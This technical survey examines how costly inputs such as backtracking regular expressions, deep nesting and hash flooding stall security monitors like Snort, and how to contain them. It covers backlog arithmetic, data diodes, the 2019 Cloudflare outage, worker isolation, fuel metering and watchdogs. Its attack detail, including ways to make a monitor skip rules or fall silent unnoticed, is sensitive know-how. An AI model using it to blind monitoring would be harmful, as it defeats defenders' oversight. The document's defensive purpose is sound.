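This defense doesn't help against a packet that makes Snort start many different rules once each. Snort normally avoids this with a quick search that rules out most of them, so it examined only about three rules for an average mail packet. Smith and colleagues made packets for which it examined 230, and these took about 13 times as long to process as ordinary mail traffic. In a similar attack using Oracle traffic, processing took about 1,000 times as long as normal. They thought better algorithms could reduce this problem but not remove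 it without changing what the rules mean.

### Defences in current engines

A regular-expression engine can use the same idea. When a backtracking engine processes `(a|a)+`, its many paths keep returning to the same combinations of state and position in the text. Recording every combination makes the running time linear in the length of the text, but the record needs an entry for each state at each character. For a pattern with 100 states and a text of a million characters, that is 100 million entries.

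Davis and colleagues showed that an engine can record only some of the states and still run in linear time. This reduced the memory for a typical slow pattern by a factor of about ten. For 90% of the slow patterns they tested, compressing the record kept its size constant however long the text was. They observed in 2021 that nobody had adopted an effective defence, but Ruby added memoization in 2022. Its developers chose to record every state, despite the extra memory this required.

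Bhuiyan and colleagues examined the engines of nine languages and found that most now have some defence.

| Language | Defence | On by default? | Reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, Go | Linear engine | Yes | Safe |
| Ruby | Memoization; time limit | Yes | Partly safe |
| Java | Limited caching | Yes | Partly safe |
| Perl | Caching; step limit | Yes | Partly safe |
| PHP | Step limit | Yes | Partly safe |
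| JavaScript (Node.js) | Additional linear engine | No | Partly safe |
| C# (.NET) | Time limit; additional linear engine | No | Partly safe |
| Python | None | – | Not safe |

An additional engine can be a small project. The one in V8, which Node.js uses, has 1,558 lines of code, about a tenth as many as the original engine. But operators of Node.js have to turn it on themselves.

The reviewers tested the defences on 500 patterns that a detection tool had classed as exponential and 500 it had classed as polynomial (quadratic, cubic and so on). They ran the patterns on old and new versions of the engines, with optional defences turned on. The number of slow patterns fell substantially in every engine that had added a defence. No exponential cases remained in C# or JavaScript, but some did in Ruby and Java, and JavaScript and Java still had polynomial ones. A monitor's developers therefore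 need to know their engine's version and settings as well as its language.

Time and step limits are easier to add than a new engine, but the right limit is hard to choose. Davis and colleagues point out that a tight limit rejects valid input, while a loose one still permits moderate attacks.

### The features that linear engines give up

Linear engines don't support some features that backtracking engines offer, such as backreferences and lookarounds. A backreference matches a repeat of text that the pattern has already captured. For example, `(\w+) \1` finds a doubled word such as "the the". An automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't store a word of arbitrary length for later comparison. A lookaround checks what comes before or after a match without including it, so a rule can match "error" only where "ignored" doesn't follow.

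Go and Rust reject these patterns. V8's linear engine passes them to the original backtracking engine, and Ruby turns off memoization for them but offers the time limit. A monitor may therefore have rules that backtrack even when its developer believes its engine is linear.

Researchers have found linear-time methods for matching some of the missing features. *Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions* (2023) describes one for lookarounds, with memory use that grows with the product of the pattern and text lengths. *Efficient Matching with Memoization for Regexes with Look-around and Atomic Grouping* (2024) extends memoization to lookarounds and atomic groups, which an engine may not re-enter after matching them. Its experiments confirmed that both time and memory grew linearly.

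Backreferences are inherently harder to match. Kumabe and Uezato consider patterns that store up to *k* pieces of text and can refer back to them any number of times. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can match all such patterns in substantially less than *n*²ᵏ time, where *n* is the length of the text. Even one stored piece can therefore require quadratic time. If a pattern refers back only once, their method takes time proportional to *n* log² *n*, which is nearly linear, but the constant factor grows too fast with the length of the pattern for the method to be practical yet.

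Developers can also rewrite a slow pattern, but this is easy to get wrong. Kumabe and Uezato discuss two published vulnerabilities that involved essentially the same pattern, which took cubic time to match. One repair only reduced this to quadratic time, while the other made it linear but changed which texts the pattern matched. The second mistake is especially awkward in a monitor, because the rule may stop matching something it was written to detect.

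Moving patterns to a different engine carries a similar risk. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a comparison of eight languages in which 25% of patterns differed in meaning or performance. An operator who replaces an engine needs to test that the old rules still raise the same alerts.

### How much of this has happened to real systems

Research on ReDoS has mostly examined patterns in isolation. Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed 35 papers and found that only seven simulated an attack from end to end, and only one measured the effect on other users. They knew of no public description of a real denial-of-service attack that used a slow regular expression, and noted that attackers still seem to prefer floods.

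They also criticise the papers' assumptions. Of the 35 papers, 33 assume a slow engine, although built-in defences have made many of those threat models obsolete. Most also assume that an attacker can send large inputs without interference. The attack in one paper needed 100,000 to a million characters to cause a ten-second delay, while common web servers limit request headers to about 8,000. *PUFFERDOS* (2026) weakens the objection about input size, since it reports that far shorter texts can cause the same delays.

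The reviewers ran their own simulations, sending slow inputs to small web applications built on ten popular libraries with known faults. The effects varied, and official severity scores were evidently a poor guide to them. A fault in the library semver, scored 5.3 out of 10, reduced the server's throughput to less than 10% of normal, while one in the library charset, scored 7.5, had little effect.

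These criticisms are aimed mainly at research on web applications, where nobody knows whether outside text reaches a given pattern. They apply less well to Snort, which routinely tests traffic against its rules, many of which are public. The 2006 fix stopped Snort from repeating whole conditions, but a single condition may still contain a regular expression that backtracks by itself.

Liu, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences*, examined the 11,385 patterns in a current set of Snort 2 rules. They could test 278 patterns that contain backreferences, and found previously unknown slow cases in 45 of them. Existing detection tools had missed 15 of these completely, because the tools are built on the assumption that each step takes constant time.

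A backreference breaks that assumption. Take the pattern `(a*)\1b`, which matches some "a"s, the same number again, and then a "b". On a text of *n* "a"s with no "b", the engine tries each possible length for the first group. Comparing the second group with it takes one step per letter, so the total is

1 + 2 + … + *n*/2,

or about *n*²/8. For 1,000 letters, that makes 125,250 steps, although the pattern has only one repeating part.

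Several of Snort's patterns combine this effect with ordinary backtracking, and their matching time grows with the cube of the text's length. The team tested two of them on a running copy of Snort 2.9, which uses the backtracking engine PCRE. Texts of about 3,000 characters took 0.6 to 1.2 seconds each. The tests didn't cover Snort 3, the newer version, or count missed intrusions, so they are weaker evidence of unmonitored time than the 2006 experiment.

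They also revealed a problem with step limits. PCRE stops after a set number of steps, which keeps the delay short, but Snort then skips the rule, so a packet can pass without an alert before Snort has finished checking it. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that lowering the limit can itself help an attacker. The monitor should record that it abandoned the match, just as it should when it rejects a document for its depth.

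## How a stall becomes unobserved time

A resource-exhaustion input may stop a monitor for a fraction of a second or for several minutes. How much activity goes unobserved depends on how fast records arrive, how many a buffer can hold, and how quickly the monitor clears the backlog.

### Backlog, loss and catching up

Suppose *a* records arrive each second, the monitor can examine *c* a second, and it stalls for *T* seconds. By the end of the stall, *aT* records have arrived. If the buffer holds only *B* records and *aT* is larger, the monitor loses the excess, *aT* − *B*. New records keep arriving while it works through the rest, so only its spare capacity, *c* − *a*, reduces the backlog:

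catch-up time = remaining backlog / (*c* − *a*).

The table shows a monitor that receives 1,000 records a second, can examine 1,200, and stalls for 60 seconds.

| | Large buffer | Buffer of 20,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Records arriving during the stall | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Records lost | 0 | 40,000 |
| Backlog when the stall ends | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Time to catch up | 300 seconds | 100 seconds |
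| Records examined late | 360,000 | 120,000 |

The monitor with the smaller buffer catches up three times as fast only because it has lost two-thirds of the records from the stall, so recovery time alone is a poor measure of the damage.

With the large buffer, a one-minute stall puts the monitor behind for six minutes. The first record to arrive during the stall waits 60 seconds. The last waits 50, because the monitor has to examine 60,000 others first, at 1,200 a second. The delay then falls steadily to zero over the 300 seconds after the stall ends.

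The small buffer loses records from the last 40 seconds of the stall if it drops new records when full, or from the first 40 seconds if it overwrites its oldest records.

Enterprise Integration Patterns, a website about connecting software systems, explains that a queue protects a system from bursts by letting the programs behind it work at their own speed, but that every queue has a finite capacity. A stall fills a queue faster than many bursts do, because the monitor removes nothing during the stall. If traffic doubled to 2,000 records a second for a minute, the working monitor would fall 48,000 records behind. A one-minute stall at normal traffic leaves it 60,000 behind, so a queue large enough for the doubled traffic may still overflow.

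The time to catch up depends heavily on spare capacity. The next table assumes the same stall and a buffer large enough to avoid losses.

| Capacity (records a second) | Spare capacity | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 minute |
| 1,200 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 1,050 | 50 | 20 minutes |
| 1,010 | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0 | Never, unless traffic falls |

All but the last of these monitors would seem equally prompt under normal conditions. Literate Java's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* (2022) describes this as "bi-modal behavior", in which queues add little delay when everything works but can quickly build up large backlogs after a failure.

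The same arithmetic limits the share of time a monitor can be stalled. At a capacity of 1,200, it needs 300 seconds to recover from each 60-second stall, so it can be stalled for at most a sixth of the time. In general, the limit is 1 − *a*/*c*. Above that limit, the backlog keeps growing, even if each stall is very short, and any buffer eventually fills. The one-kilobyte XML documents that take Expat about 42 milliseconds each would reach the limit at four a second.

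### Late records and lost records

A monitor that examines a record late can still raise an alert, and investigators can still use the record. Neither is possible if the record is lost, as happened to the packets that the operating system dropped before Bro could read them.

A delay in monitoring matters if it removes the chance to stop an action. Suppose an action takes *h* seconds to do its harm, and the defenders need *r* seconds to stop it once the monitor has examined the record. If the monitor is *d* seconds late, the defenders can prevent the harm only if *d* + *r* is less than *h*.

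Staff who need ten minutes to respond are already too late to stop harm that takes less than ten minutes. A 60-second delay also makes them too late for harm that takes between ten and eleven minutes, but they still have time to stop anything slower. If a program responds automatically within one second, the same delay makes it too late for harm that takes between one and 61 seconds. An operator who has invested in a fast response therefore usually has more to lose from a short stall.

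Many investigations run on a much longer timescale. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with agencies from several other countries, warns that delays in collecting logs also delay the discovery of incidents. It also says that organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and that some malware stays on a network for 70 to 200 days before causing overt harm. In such cases, examining a record five minutes late makes no difference, but losing it might, because investigators may need it to work out how the intruder got in.

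The watched machine may have its own copy of a record that the monitor lost. That copy is unreliable because many systems overwrite old logs when they run out of space, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that some intruders alter or delete local logs to avoid detection. If the operator instead stores raw records out of the watched party's reach before the monitor parses them, a stall delays the records but doesn't lose them.

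After a stall, the monitor could examine the newest records first and use its spare capacity for the backlog. This restores prompt alerts immediately, though the backlog still takes 300 seconds to clear in the example. It also disrupts rules that depend on order, such as one that looks for a successful login after several failures. Those rules need the source's timestamp for each event. If the monitor used its own clock, the backlog's events would appear closer together than they were, and a rule that counts failed logins per minute could raise a false alarm.

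### Restart loops

A crash can stop a monitor for far longer than one restart takes. Many systems hold incoming records in a queue on disk and remove each record only after the monitor has finished with it, so that a crash doesn't lose the record in progress. If that record caused the crash, the monitor enters a restart loop, in which it reads the record again after each restart and crashes again.

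Suppose a restart takes 20 seconds, and the record at the front of the queue is a deeply nested document that overflows the stack within a millisecond. In an hour the monitor restarts about 180 times and examines no records, while 3.6 million records pile up. Once somebody removes the document, a monitor with a spare capacity of 200 records a second needs five hours to catch up.

A restart loop can escape notice if the operator's checking program only confirms that the monitor's process exists. That check will usually pass, because the process is starting up nearly all the time.

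The monitor can avoid the loop by removing each record from the queue before processing it, but a crash then destroys the record that caused it. Similarly, when a monitor of live traffic such as Bro restarts, the packet that caused the crash is gone, so it doesn't cause a loop unless the sender repeats it.

A common remedy is a dead-letter queue, a separate store for records that a program has repeatedly failed to process. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* lists running a message queue without a dead-letter queue, or without an alarm on the dead-letter queue's volume, as a common mistake. With a limit of three attempts, the loop in the example would end after about a minute. The alarm is especially important for a monitor, since nobody has examined the records in the dead-letter queue and at least one may be hostile. If the system handles records in batches, it may set aside several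 hundred harmless ones along with the one that caused the crash.

### No backpressure on a one-way link

Most networked programs use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver confirms what has arrived. These confirmations provide backpressure and let the sender resend missing data, but they need a return path, which a one-way link doesn't have.

Data diodes can carry TCP traffic by using a separate connection on each side. OPSWAT's *Streams (TCP, UDP, Syslog, HTTP)*, a product manual, describes a server on the sending side that accepts the sender's connection, extracts the data and passes it over an optical fibre. A server on the receiving side then opens a new connection to the destination, which could be a monitor. Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* also describes an intermediary computer on each side. The confirmations the sender receives come from the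 nearer server and show only that the data has reached that server.

When the monitor stalls, its connection slows down the server on the receiving side. That server can't pass the slowdown back across the fibre, so it buffers whatever arrives and loses data when the buffer overruns. By default, OPSWAT's buffer holds 5,000 entries of up to 9,000 bytes each. If each entry contains one record, this covers five seconds at 1,000 records a second. Operators can enlarge the buffer, but this uses more memory.

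The loss can also exceed *aT* − *B*, because this diode discards the buffer's entire contents when it overruns. In the 60-second example, a buffer of 20,000 records would overrun after 20 seconds and after 40, and would be full again at the end. If the stall lasted one second longer, the buffer would overrun a third time, and the loss would rise from about 40,000 records to about 60,000.

An operator can cap the sender's transmission rate, but the cap does not change when the monitor stalls. It also does little against a small record that takes many resources to process.

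The link itself may lose very little. In *packetloss explained*, the developers of an open-source data diode report that most of their packet loss occurred on the receiving computer. The application read its queue too slowly, and the operating system dropped the packets that didn't fit. A longer queue helped only with small bursts.

Westmacott's *Unidirectional Networking* (2003) suggests reducing losses by sending data more than once or by adding error-correction codes, which let the receiver reconstruct missing parts if enough of the rest has arrived. These codes suit scattered losses and are unlikely to fill a gap of 40 seconds. Sending each record twice in quick succession makes a stall worse, because a buffer of 20,000 records then fills in 10 seconds instead of 20. A second copy sent ten minutes later could arrive after the monitor has recovered, but the monitor would then receive 2,000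 records a second in normal operation and would have to recognise and discard the duplicates quickly to keep up.

Some industrial software has a store-and-forward feature, which saves data when a connection fails and sends it when the connection returns. Dillon (2026), in *Data Diodes and Store-and-Forward*, explains that this can't work automatically across a true diode, because the sending program can't detect whether the other side has failed, what it received or when it recovered. According to the manual for Cogent DataHub, one such program, a user can manually move the starting point back and resend the data from there. This recovers the missing data but duplicates some of the rest.

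Duplicates can distort a monitor's counts, so that three failed logins look like six. Replaying the 60,000 records from the example would also take at least five minutes of spare capacity. If the replay includes the record that caused the stall, the monitor stalls again unless the operator has removed that record or limited the work it can cause. If the watched party controls the stored copy, it can alter records before anyone replays them.

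### Can the sender see the stall?

The sender also can't see the monitor's condition over a one-way link. Westmacott writes that a remote observer can't tell whether a receive-only computer is even turned on, although the computer remains open to denial of service. This would make a rare stall, such as Bro's during rehashing, even harder for an attacker to exploit.

Some products sold as one-way links return information by design. Airbus (2025) advertises a "software data diode" that gives users immediate feedback through HTTP status codes, such as success or error. If an error code reflects a problem on the receiving side, the sender could learn from it that the monitor has fallen behind.

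A one-way link that relies on software settings can also leak by accident. Its operator typically uses UDP, a protocol that needs no confirmations, and sets network rules to block replies. But Westmacott notes that some systems, including Linux and Solaris, return an error message if they have nothing to handle UDP. Computers commonly send a similar message when no program is listening for the data, such as after a monitor crashes. A mistake in the network rules could let that message through, whereas a hardware diode has no return path.

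The operator's reaction may also reveal the stall. Anyone who controls the sending side can see a request to resend old data or a change to the transmission rate. They can also see a safety mechanism halt the watched system when the monitor stops producing output. In these cases, though, the operator or the safety mechanism has already detected the problem.

The watched party might also notice that nobody has responded to an event that usually gets a response. This is weak evidence of a stall, since the monitor may have missed the event or its staff may have ignored it.

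### Official guidance on importing data

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in six other countries, covers networks that control industrial equipment. It cautions that a diode "solely ensures data directionality". If untrusted content crosses a diode and software on the trusted side then parses it to make it safe, the NCSC does not regard the arrangement as a cross domain solution. At a minimum, it expects hardware to verify the content's structure, to reduce the risk from faults in software parsers.

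The guidance nonetheless recommends diodes for bringing logs and network recordings, which it describes as hard to inspect, into an isolated monitoring environment. A software parser may well be the first thing there to interpret the data. The recommendation makes sense for confidentiality, because an intruder who broke into the monitor couldn't send data out through the diode, but the diode doesn't keep the monitor running.

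Hardware that verifies structure could reject a document that is nested too deeply or has an oversized field. It would probably be less effective against hash flooding, in which each key looks ordinary, or against valid text that makes a rule backtrack.

The NCSC also recommends simple data formats that a receiver can check against a schema, which describes the permitted structure and values. If a field contains encoded data, the NCSC advises decoding it and checking the result. Like any content filter, a checker that does this needs its own limits.

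Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a vendor's brochure, says its product complies with an older NCSC design pattern for importing files. The product turns complex files into simpler ones that hardware can verify. The converter has to open the complex file first, so a file that takes excessive resources to process may stall the converter instead of the monitor. The monitor then stays responsive but receives nothing, which leaves the same gap unless somebody notices that records have stopped arriving.

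The NCSC is phasing out its import and export patterns and will replace them over time, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) presents cross domain as a way to understand and reduce the risks in data flows, rather than as a single appliance between two networks. Digital Watch reports that the guidance describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in the data as it moves. Each function can stall, so an operator has to work out the backlog and buffer size for every stage, not only for the monitor at the end.

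### The Cloudflare outage of 2 July 2019

An inline monitor that stalls can stop the activity it monitors. Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers that pass traffic between websites and their visitors. Its web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests and blocks those that look like attacks. On 2 July 2019, one new WAF rule used up the processors that handled web traffic on every server. Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages.

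The company's chief technology officer, Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, gives the following times.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:42 | An automatic process starts to deploy the rule |
| 13:45 | A routine test of the WAF raises the first alert |
| 14:00 | Engineers identify the WAF as the cause |
| 14:07 | They switch off the WAF worldwide |
| 14:09 | Traffic and processor use return to normal |
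| 14:52 | They switch the WAF back on |

Ordinary traffic had triggered the failure, though Cloudflare staff at first suspected an attack. The rule contained a regular expression that backtracked heavily. Its slow part was equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, which matches any text, then any text again, then an equals sign and any further text. A backtracking engine needs 23 steps to match "x=x" with this pattern, but 555 steps if 20 "x"s follow the equals sign. Cloudflare had deployed the rule in a trial mode that blocked nothing, but the WAF still ran it on real requests.

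Weeks before the outage, engineers reworking the WAF to reduce its processor use mistakenly removed a protection that would have helped prevent a regular expression from using too much processor time. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, an outside analysis of the outage, treats this as a typical side effect of changing a complex system.

Cloudflare's tests checked that the WAF blocked the right requests and let the others through, but did not check for excessive processor use. The company released most software in stages, starting with a location that only its employees used, but it sent WAF rules to every server within seconds so it could respond quickly to new attacks.

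The outage also made the repair harder. Engineers could not log in to their control panel because the login service ran on the failed network, and some had lost access because they rarely used the panel. They had to use a bypass they had little practice with. The plan for withdrawing a rule required two full builds of the WAF, which would have taken too long, so they used a switch that disables one component everywhere.

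Traffic recovered within two minutes of this step, compared with the five minutes a passive monitor needs in the earlier example. An inline monitor builds up less backlog during a long stall because visitors receive errors or give up. The failure was also easy to notice because websites stopped working. The operator of a stalled passive monitor may have no such sign.

Little traffic could pass unexamined during the 27-minute outage because most of it was stopped. The main gap came when Cloudflare ended the outage by making the WAF fail open, which let traffic flow without it for 45 minutes, from 14:07 to 14:52. Graham-Cumming notes that Cloudflare's other protections continued to operate. Failing open was a reasonable choice for a company whose customers' websites were unreachable, but an operator more worried about unexamined activity than about an interruption might have kept traffic stopped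 until the WAF was working again.

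## Containing a costly input

Seeded hash tables, depth limits and memoization each stop one kind of costly input. A monitor can also limit the resources that any single record may use, whatever makes the record costly. Such a monitor would handle each record as follows:

1. Store the raw bytes before interpreting them.
2. Refuse to process a record above a fixed size.
3. Pass the record to a separate process with limits on time, processor use and memory.
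4. Kill that process if it reaches a limit.
5. Set the record aside and continue with the next one.
6. Report what happened.

### From arrival to report

The receiving program writes each record to disk with a serial number and an arrival time. It doesn't decompress or parse anything, so its work depends only on how many bytes arrive, and a 42 kB decompression bomb takes up 42 kB on disk. Investigators can return to the record even if every later stage fails. If 1,000 one-kilobyte records arrive each second, the store grows by about 86 GB a day, so the operator has to decide how long to keep them.

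The receiver should enforce the size cap by counting bytes as they arrive. A size cap does little against exponential growth but is very effective against quadratic growth, where lowering the cap from 100 kB to 10 kB cuts the longest possible delay by a factor of 100.

A separate worker process then decompresses the record, parses it and matches it against the rules. Processes don't share ordinary memory, so if one worker overflows its stack, the receiver and the other workers keep running. Apache Tika, a program that extracts text from PDFs and other documents, relies on this separation as its primary defence. Its server runs every parse in a separate process, and the operator can't turn this off. Its documentation also advises against running the parser in the same process as a search system or anything else that must stay available.

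The operating system can limit each worker's memory and processor time. On Linux, the standard processor-time limit counts whole seconds over the life of the process, so a worker that handles thousands of records can reach it through ordinary work. A worker waiting for a disk or a lock uses almost no processor time and may never reach the limit. The receiver therefore also needs to measure the elapsed time for each record and kill the worker if a record takes too long.

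On Linux, a process can't catch or ignore a kill signal (SIGKILL). A request to stop is less reliable because it depends on code that the worker may never reach. If the parser starts other processes, the limits and the kill signal have to cover the whole group.

Before handing a record to a worker, the receiver should note on disk that the attempt has begun. If the whole machine crashes, the receiver can then skip that record after restarting and avoid a restart loop. If only the worker is killed, the receiver moves the record to a separate store and starts a new worker. Apache ManifoldCF's *Improve tika-server robustness via -spawnChild*, a suggestion to developers of a program that uses Tika, warns that the server can go down for a few seconds while restarting and that clients have to handle the resulting errors.

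The report should give the record's serial number, source and size, and the limit it reached. It shouldn't include the record itself, because the program that displays alerts would then have to parse the same input.

### Limits inside and outside the parser

A parser's own checks cover only the dangers its programmers thought of, such as deep nesting or too many entities. The operating system measures memory and processor time directly, so a limit it enforces would have stopped Envoy's decompressor, whose ratio check was in the wrong loop, and Expat when XML documents made it allocate too much memory without producing much output.

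A time limit inside the parser can also fail because programs often implement one by checking the clock between steps. If a single step takes an hour, the program doesn't reach the next check for an hour. Node.js, for example, normally runs a program's JavaScript on one thread and starts a timer's code only when the current code has finished. If a regular expression backtracks for an hour, a ten-second timer set beforehand fires only after the match ends, and it never fires if the match never ends.

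A timer running on a second thread can detect that time is up, but it may have no safe way to stop the first thread. In Java, for example, a program can interrupt a thread, but a thread stuck in a loop that doesn't check for interrupts keeps running until the whole process ends. Similarly, ClamAV's daemon kept the processor busy after the program that requested the scan had stopped waiting.

Isolation works best for stages that handle each record independently, because killing a worker then loses only the record in progress. It works less well for a monitor's tables, which hold data from thousands of earlier records. If colliding keys slow down the process that keeps the failed-login counts, killing it destroys the counts. Even with isolation, these tables need secret hash seeds or a data structure with good worst-case performance.

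### How short the time limit has to be

Suppose a monitor has four workers that can each examine 300 ordinary records a second, for a total of 1,200, and 1,000 records arrive each second. A costly record occupies one worker for *L* seconds, the time limit, and replacing the worker takes another 0.1 seconds. During that time the worker could have examined 300 × (*L* + 0.1) ordinary records. The monitor has spare capacity for 200 a second, so the number of costly records it can absorb each second is

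200 / (300 × (*L* + 0.1)).

| Time limit | Costly records the monitor can absorb |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3.3 a second |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.1 a second |
| 2 seconds | one every 3 seconds |
| 2 minutes (ClamAV's default from 2019) | one every 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | one every 7.5 minutes |

At higher rates the backlog grows until the buffer overflows. The five-minute limit comes from a sample configuration for Apache Tika. It may suit a program that extracts text from long documents overnight, but four slow records arriving together would stop this monitor for five minutes. A half-second limit is still 150 times as long as an ordinary record takes.

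### Counting instructions

Time limits are imprecise because the same record takes longer on a busy machine. A monitor can instead count the instructions the parser executes. WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, makes this fairly easy. A developer compiles the parser to WebAssembly, and a program called a runtime executes it.

Some runtimes, including Wasmtime, offer a counter called fuel. The monitor gives the parser a fixed amount for each record, most instructions use one unit, and the runtime stops the parser when none is left. The runtime adds the counting code itself, including in every loop, so a parser stuck in a loop can't avoid it. With the same parser, runtime version and amount of fuel, the parser runs out of fuel at the same point in a given record on any machine, so an engineer can reproduce the failure exactly. The runtime can also cap the parser's memory.

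A parser limited to 10 million instructions stops after about ten milliseconds if it executes a billion a second. But some instructions take much longer than others. One that fetches data from main memory can take dozens of times as long as one that finds it in the processor's cache, and one that copies a large block of memory can take longer still. If the parser calls a function outside WebAssembly, such as a fast decompressor supplied by the monitor, the fuel counter doesn't measure the work done there. Metering therefore works best together with a limit on elapsed time. Counting instructions also slows the parsing of ordinary records somewhat.

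### Formats with a fixed cost

An operator who controls the telemetry format can avoid much of this problem by giving every record the same fixed layout. For example, each record could be 256 bytes long, with the time in the first eight bytes, a user number in the next four and an event code in the next two. The parser reads each field once from a known position. There is no compression, nesting or reference to expand, so every record takes about the same work to parse.

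The format has to leave out anything that doesn't fit, such as the end of a very long file name. It also limits only the work of parsing, so a sender can still choose user numbers that collide in an unseeded hash table. When a rule matches a pattern against a 64-byte text field, a quadratic-time pattern needs about 4,000 steps, which is harmless, but an exponential-time pattern could need more than 10¹⁹.

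### Separating costly records from the rest

Time limits don't help much against records that are only moderately slow to process, such as the packets in a cache-miss attack. Network monitors often search traffic for thousands of strings at once with a large automaton. Ordinary traffic mostly uses a few of its states, which fit in the processor's cache. A sender can design packets that visit many rarely used states, forcing the processor to wait repeatedly for main memory. The number of steps stays proportional to the packet's length, so even a linear-time engine is vulnerable.

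*MCA2* (Afek, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2012) uses multiple processor cores to defend against this attack. Each core quickly identifies suspicious "heavy" packets and diverts them to a few cores reserved for them, while the rest continue processing ordinary traffic. The table shows how much throughput Snort's search engine lost.

| Malicious packets | Without MCA2 | With MCA2, no packets dropped | With MCA2, heavy packets may be dropped |
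|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | over 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 23% |

Diversion helps only if four conditions hold. The monitor must recognise a heavy packet before spending much time on it. Moving the packet to another core must take much less work than processing it. The machine must have enough cores to reserve some without slowing ordinary traffic. The reserved cores must keep up with the heavy packets, or the operator must accept that some will wait or be dropped.

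These attacks needed a large share of the traffic, unlike the 2006 attack on Snort, which needed only 0.04%. Packets that each take three seconds would soon overwhelm the reserved cores, so processing on those cores needs a time limit too.

A monitor can also change the order in which it processes packets. In *SurgeProtector*, Atre, Sadok and colleagues (2022) measure an attack by its displacement factor, the amount of innocent traffic lost per unit of attack traffic. If a monitor is running at full capacity with packets that each take two units of work, and an attacker adds one that takes ten, the monitor has to drop five innocent packets. A published attack on Open vSwitch, a software network switch, reached a displacement factor of 12,000.

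Operating systems often protect users from each other by giving each an equal share of processor time. This doesn't work well for network traffic, because an attacker can forge source addresses and appear to be many users.

SurgeProtector processes packets in order of work per bit, lowest first. A packet that needs more work per bit waits until those that need less are done, and the monitor drops it if the overload continues. Suppose an attack packet of *p* bits takes *z* seconds per bit to process. It goes ahead of an innocent packet only if the innocent packet takes at least *z* seconds per bit. In the *zp* seconds spent on the attack packet, the monitor could have processed at most *zp*/*z* = *p* bits of the innocent traffic it displaced. The displacement factor, the number of innocent bits displaced per attack bit, therefore never exceeds 1, so the attacker needs at least as much bandwidth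 as in an ordinary flood.

Atre and colleagues added SurgeProtector to Pigasus, an open-source intrusion detector. One of Pigasus's weak points was its list of packets that had arrived out of order, which it searched from the beginning whenever another arrived. Without SurgeProtector, each bit of attack traffic displaced about 300 bits of innocent traffic in simulations. With it, each attack bit displaced at most 0.4 innocent bits in practice, and the loss of innocent traffic under the worst attack fell by 90% to 99%.

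The proof assumes that each packet's processing time is known in advance, but in practice the monitor has to estimate it. In *Robust Heuristics*, Chiang, Atre and Sadok (2022) found that the bound no longer holds if the monitor corrects a bad estimate by interrupting a packet that takes too long and putting it back in the queue with a higher estimate, because an attacker can then turn innocent traffic against the system. This result is a serious concern for any monitor designed to retry records after a time-out.

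The proof also excludes attacks that slow down other people's packets, such as hash flooding.

SurgeProtector's results measure how well innocent traffic gets through. A monitor's operator may care just as much about the packets that take the most processing, which are the first to go unexamined when the monitor is overloaded.

### Detecting a stalled monitor

Even a well-contained monitor can stop, for example because of a fault in the receiver. A common safeguard is a heartbeat, a signal the monitor sends at regular intervals to a separate program called a watchdog. If the monitor sends one every five seconds and the watchdog raises an alarm after 15 seconds of silence, the alarm comes 10 to 15 seconds after a stall begins. With a shorter wait, the watchdog detects stalls sooner but raises more false alarms when the machine is briefly busy.

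Programmers often send the heartbeat from its own thread, which can keep running while the thread that examines records is stuck, so the heartbeat is more useful if it reports progress. Because the receiver has numbered and stored every record, the watchdog can compare the latest stored record with the oldest one that the monitor hasn't finished. If 60,000 records are waiting and 1,000 arrive each second, the monitor is about a minute behind. If none are waiting, it is idle. This comparison also reveals a slowdown made up of many small delays.

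A monitor can also finish processing a record without examining it properly, as Snort does when it skips a rule after too many steps. An operator can check for this by regularly inserting a harmless test record that should trigger a known alert. A routine test gave Cloudflare the first warning of its 2019 outage.

The watchdog should run on a different machine from the monitor, so that the monitor's full disk or exhausted memory can't stop it too. It needs only a few numbers in a fixed format, so it never has to parse telemetry. If the monitor is behind a one-way link, the watchdog should be on the same side as the monitor. Somebody also has to notice if the watchdog's reports stop.

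Heartbeats are also useful between a receiver and its workers. A Java process that runs out of memory may continue very slowly or stop accepting connections instead of exiting. Apache Tika's *Package org.apache.tika.server* lists separate settings for the interval between pings, the wait for a missing ping, the time allowed for a task or a restart, and the maximum number of restarts.

### Finding slow inputs before release

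A fuzzer tests a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Conventional fuzzers look mainly for crashes and keep inputs that make the program run code it hasn't run before. Slow inputs usually make a program repeat the same code many times, so these fuzzers tend to discard them.

*SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues, 2017) describes a fuzzer that searches for inputs that make a program do more work. It makes small random changes to an input, counts roughly how many instructions the program executes, and keeps the changes that increase the count. It uses this count instead of running time, which varies too much with whatever else the processor is doing.

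The SlowFuzz paper illustrates its method with a simple version of quicksort that is slowest when its input is already sorted. The list 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 makes it execute 37 lines of code. Changing the 8 to a 1 raises this to 52, so SlowFuzz keeps the new list and continues changing it until it reaches a sorted list. SlowFuzz needs no information about how quicksort works. In tests on 64-byte inputs, it reached about 84% of the theoretical worst case after a million attempts.

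After about an hour of testing the compression program bzip2, SlowFuzz began to find compressed files of at most 250 bytes that took around 0.2 seconds to decompress, roughly 300 times as long as its earlier files had taken. Part of the slowdown came from an obsolete feature that bzip2 still supports for old files. Five of these slow files a second, totaling at most 1.25 kB, would fully occupy one worker.

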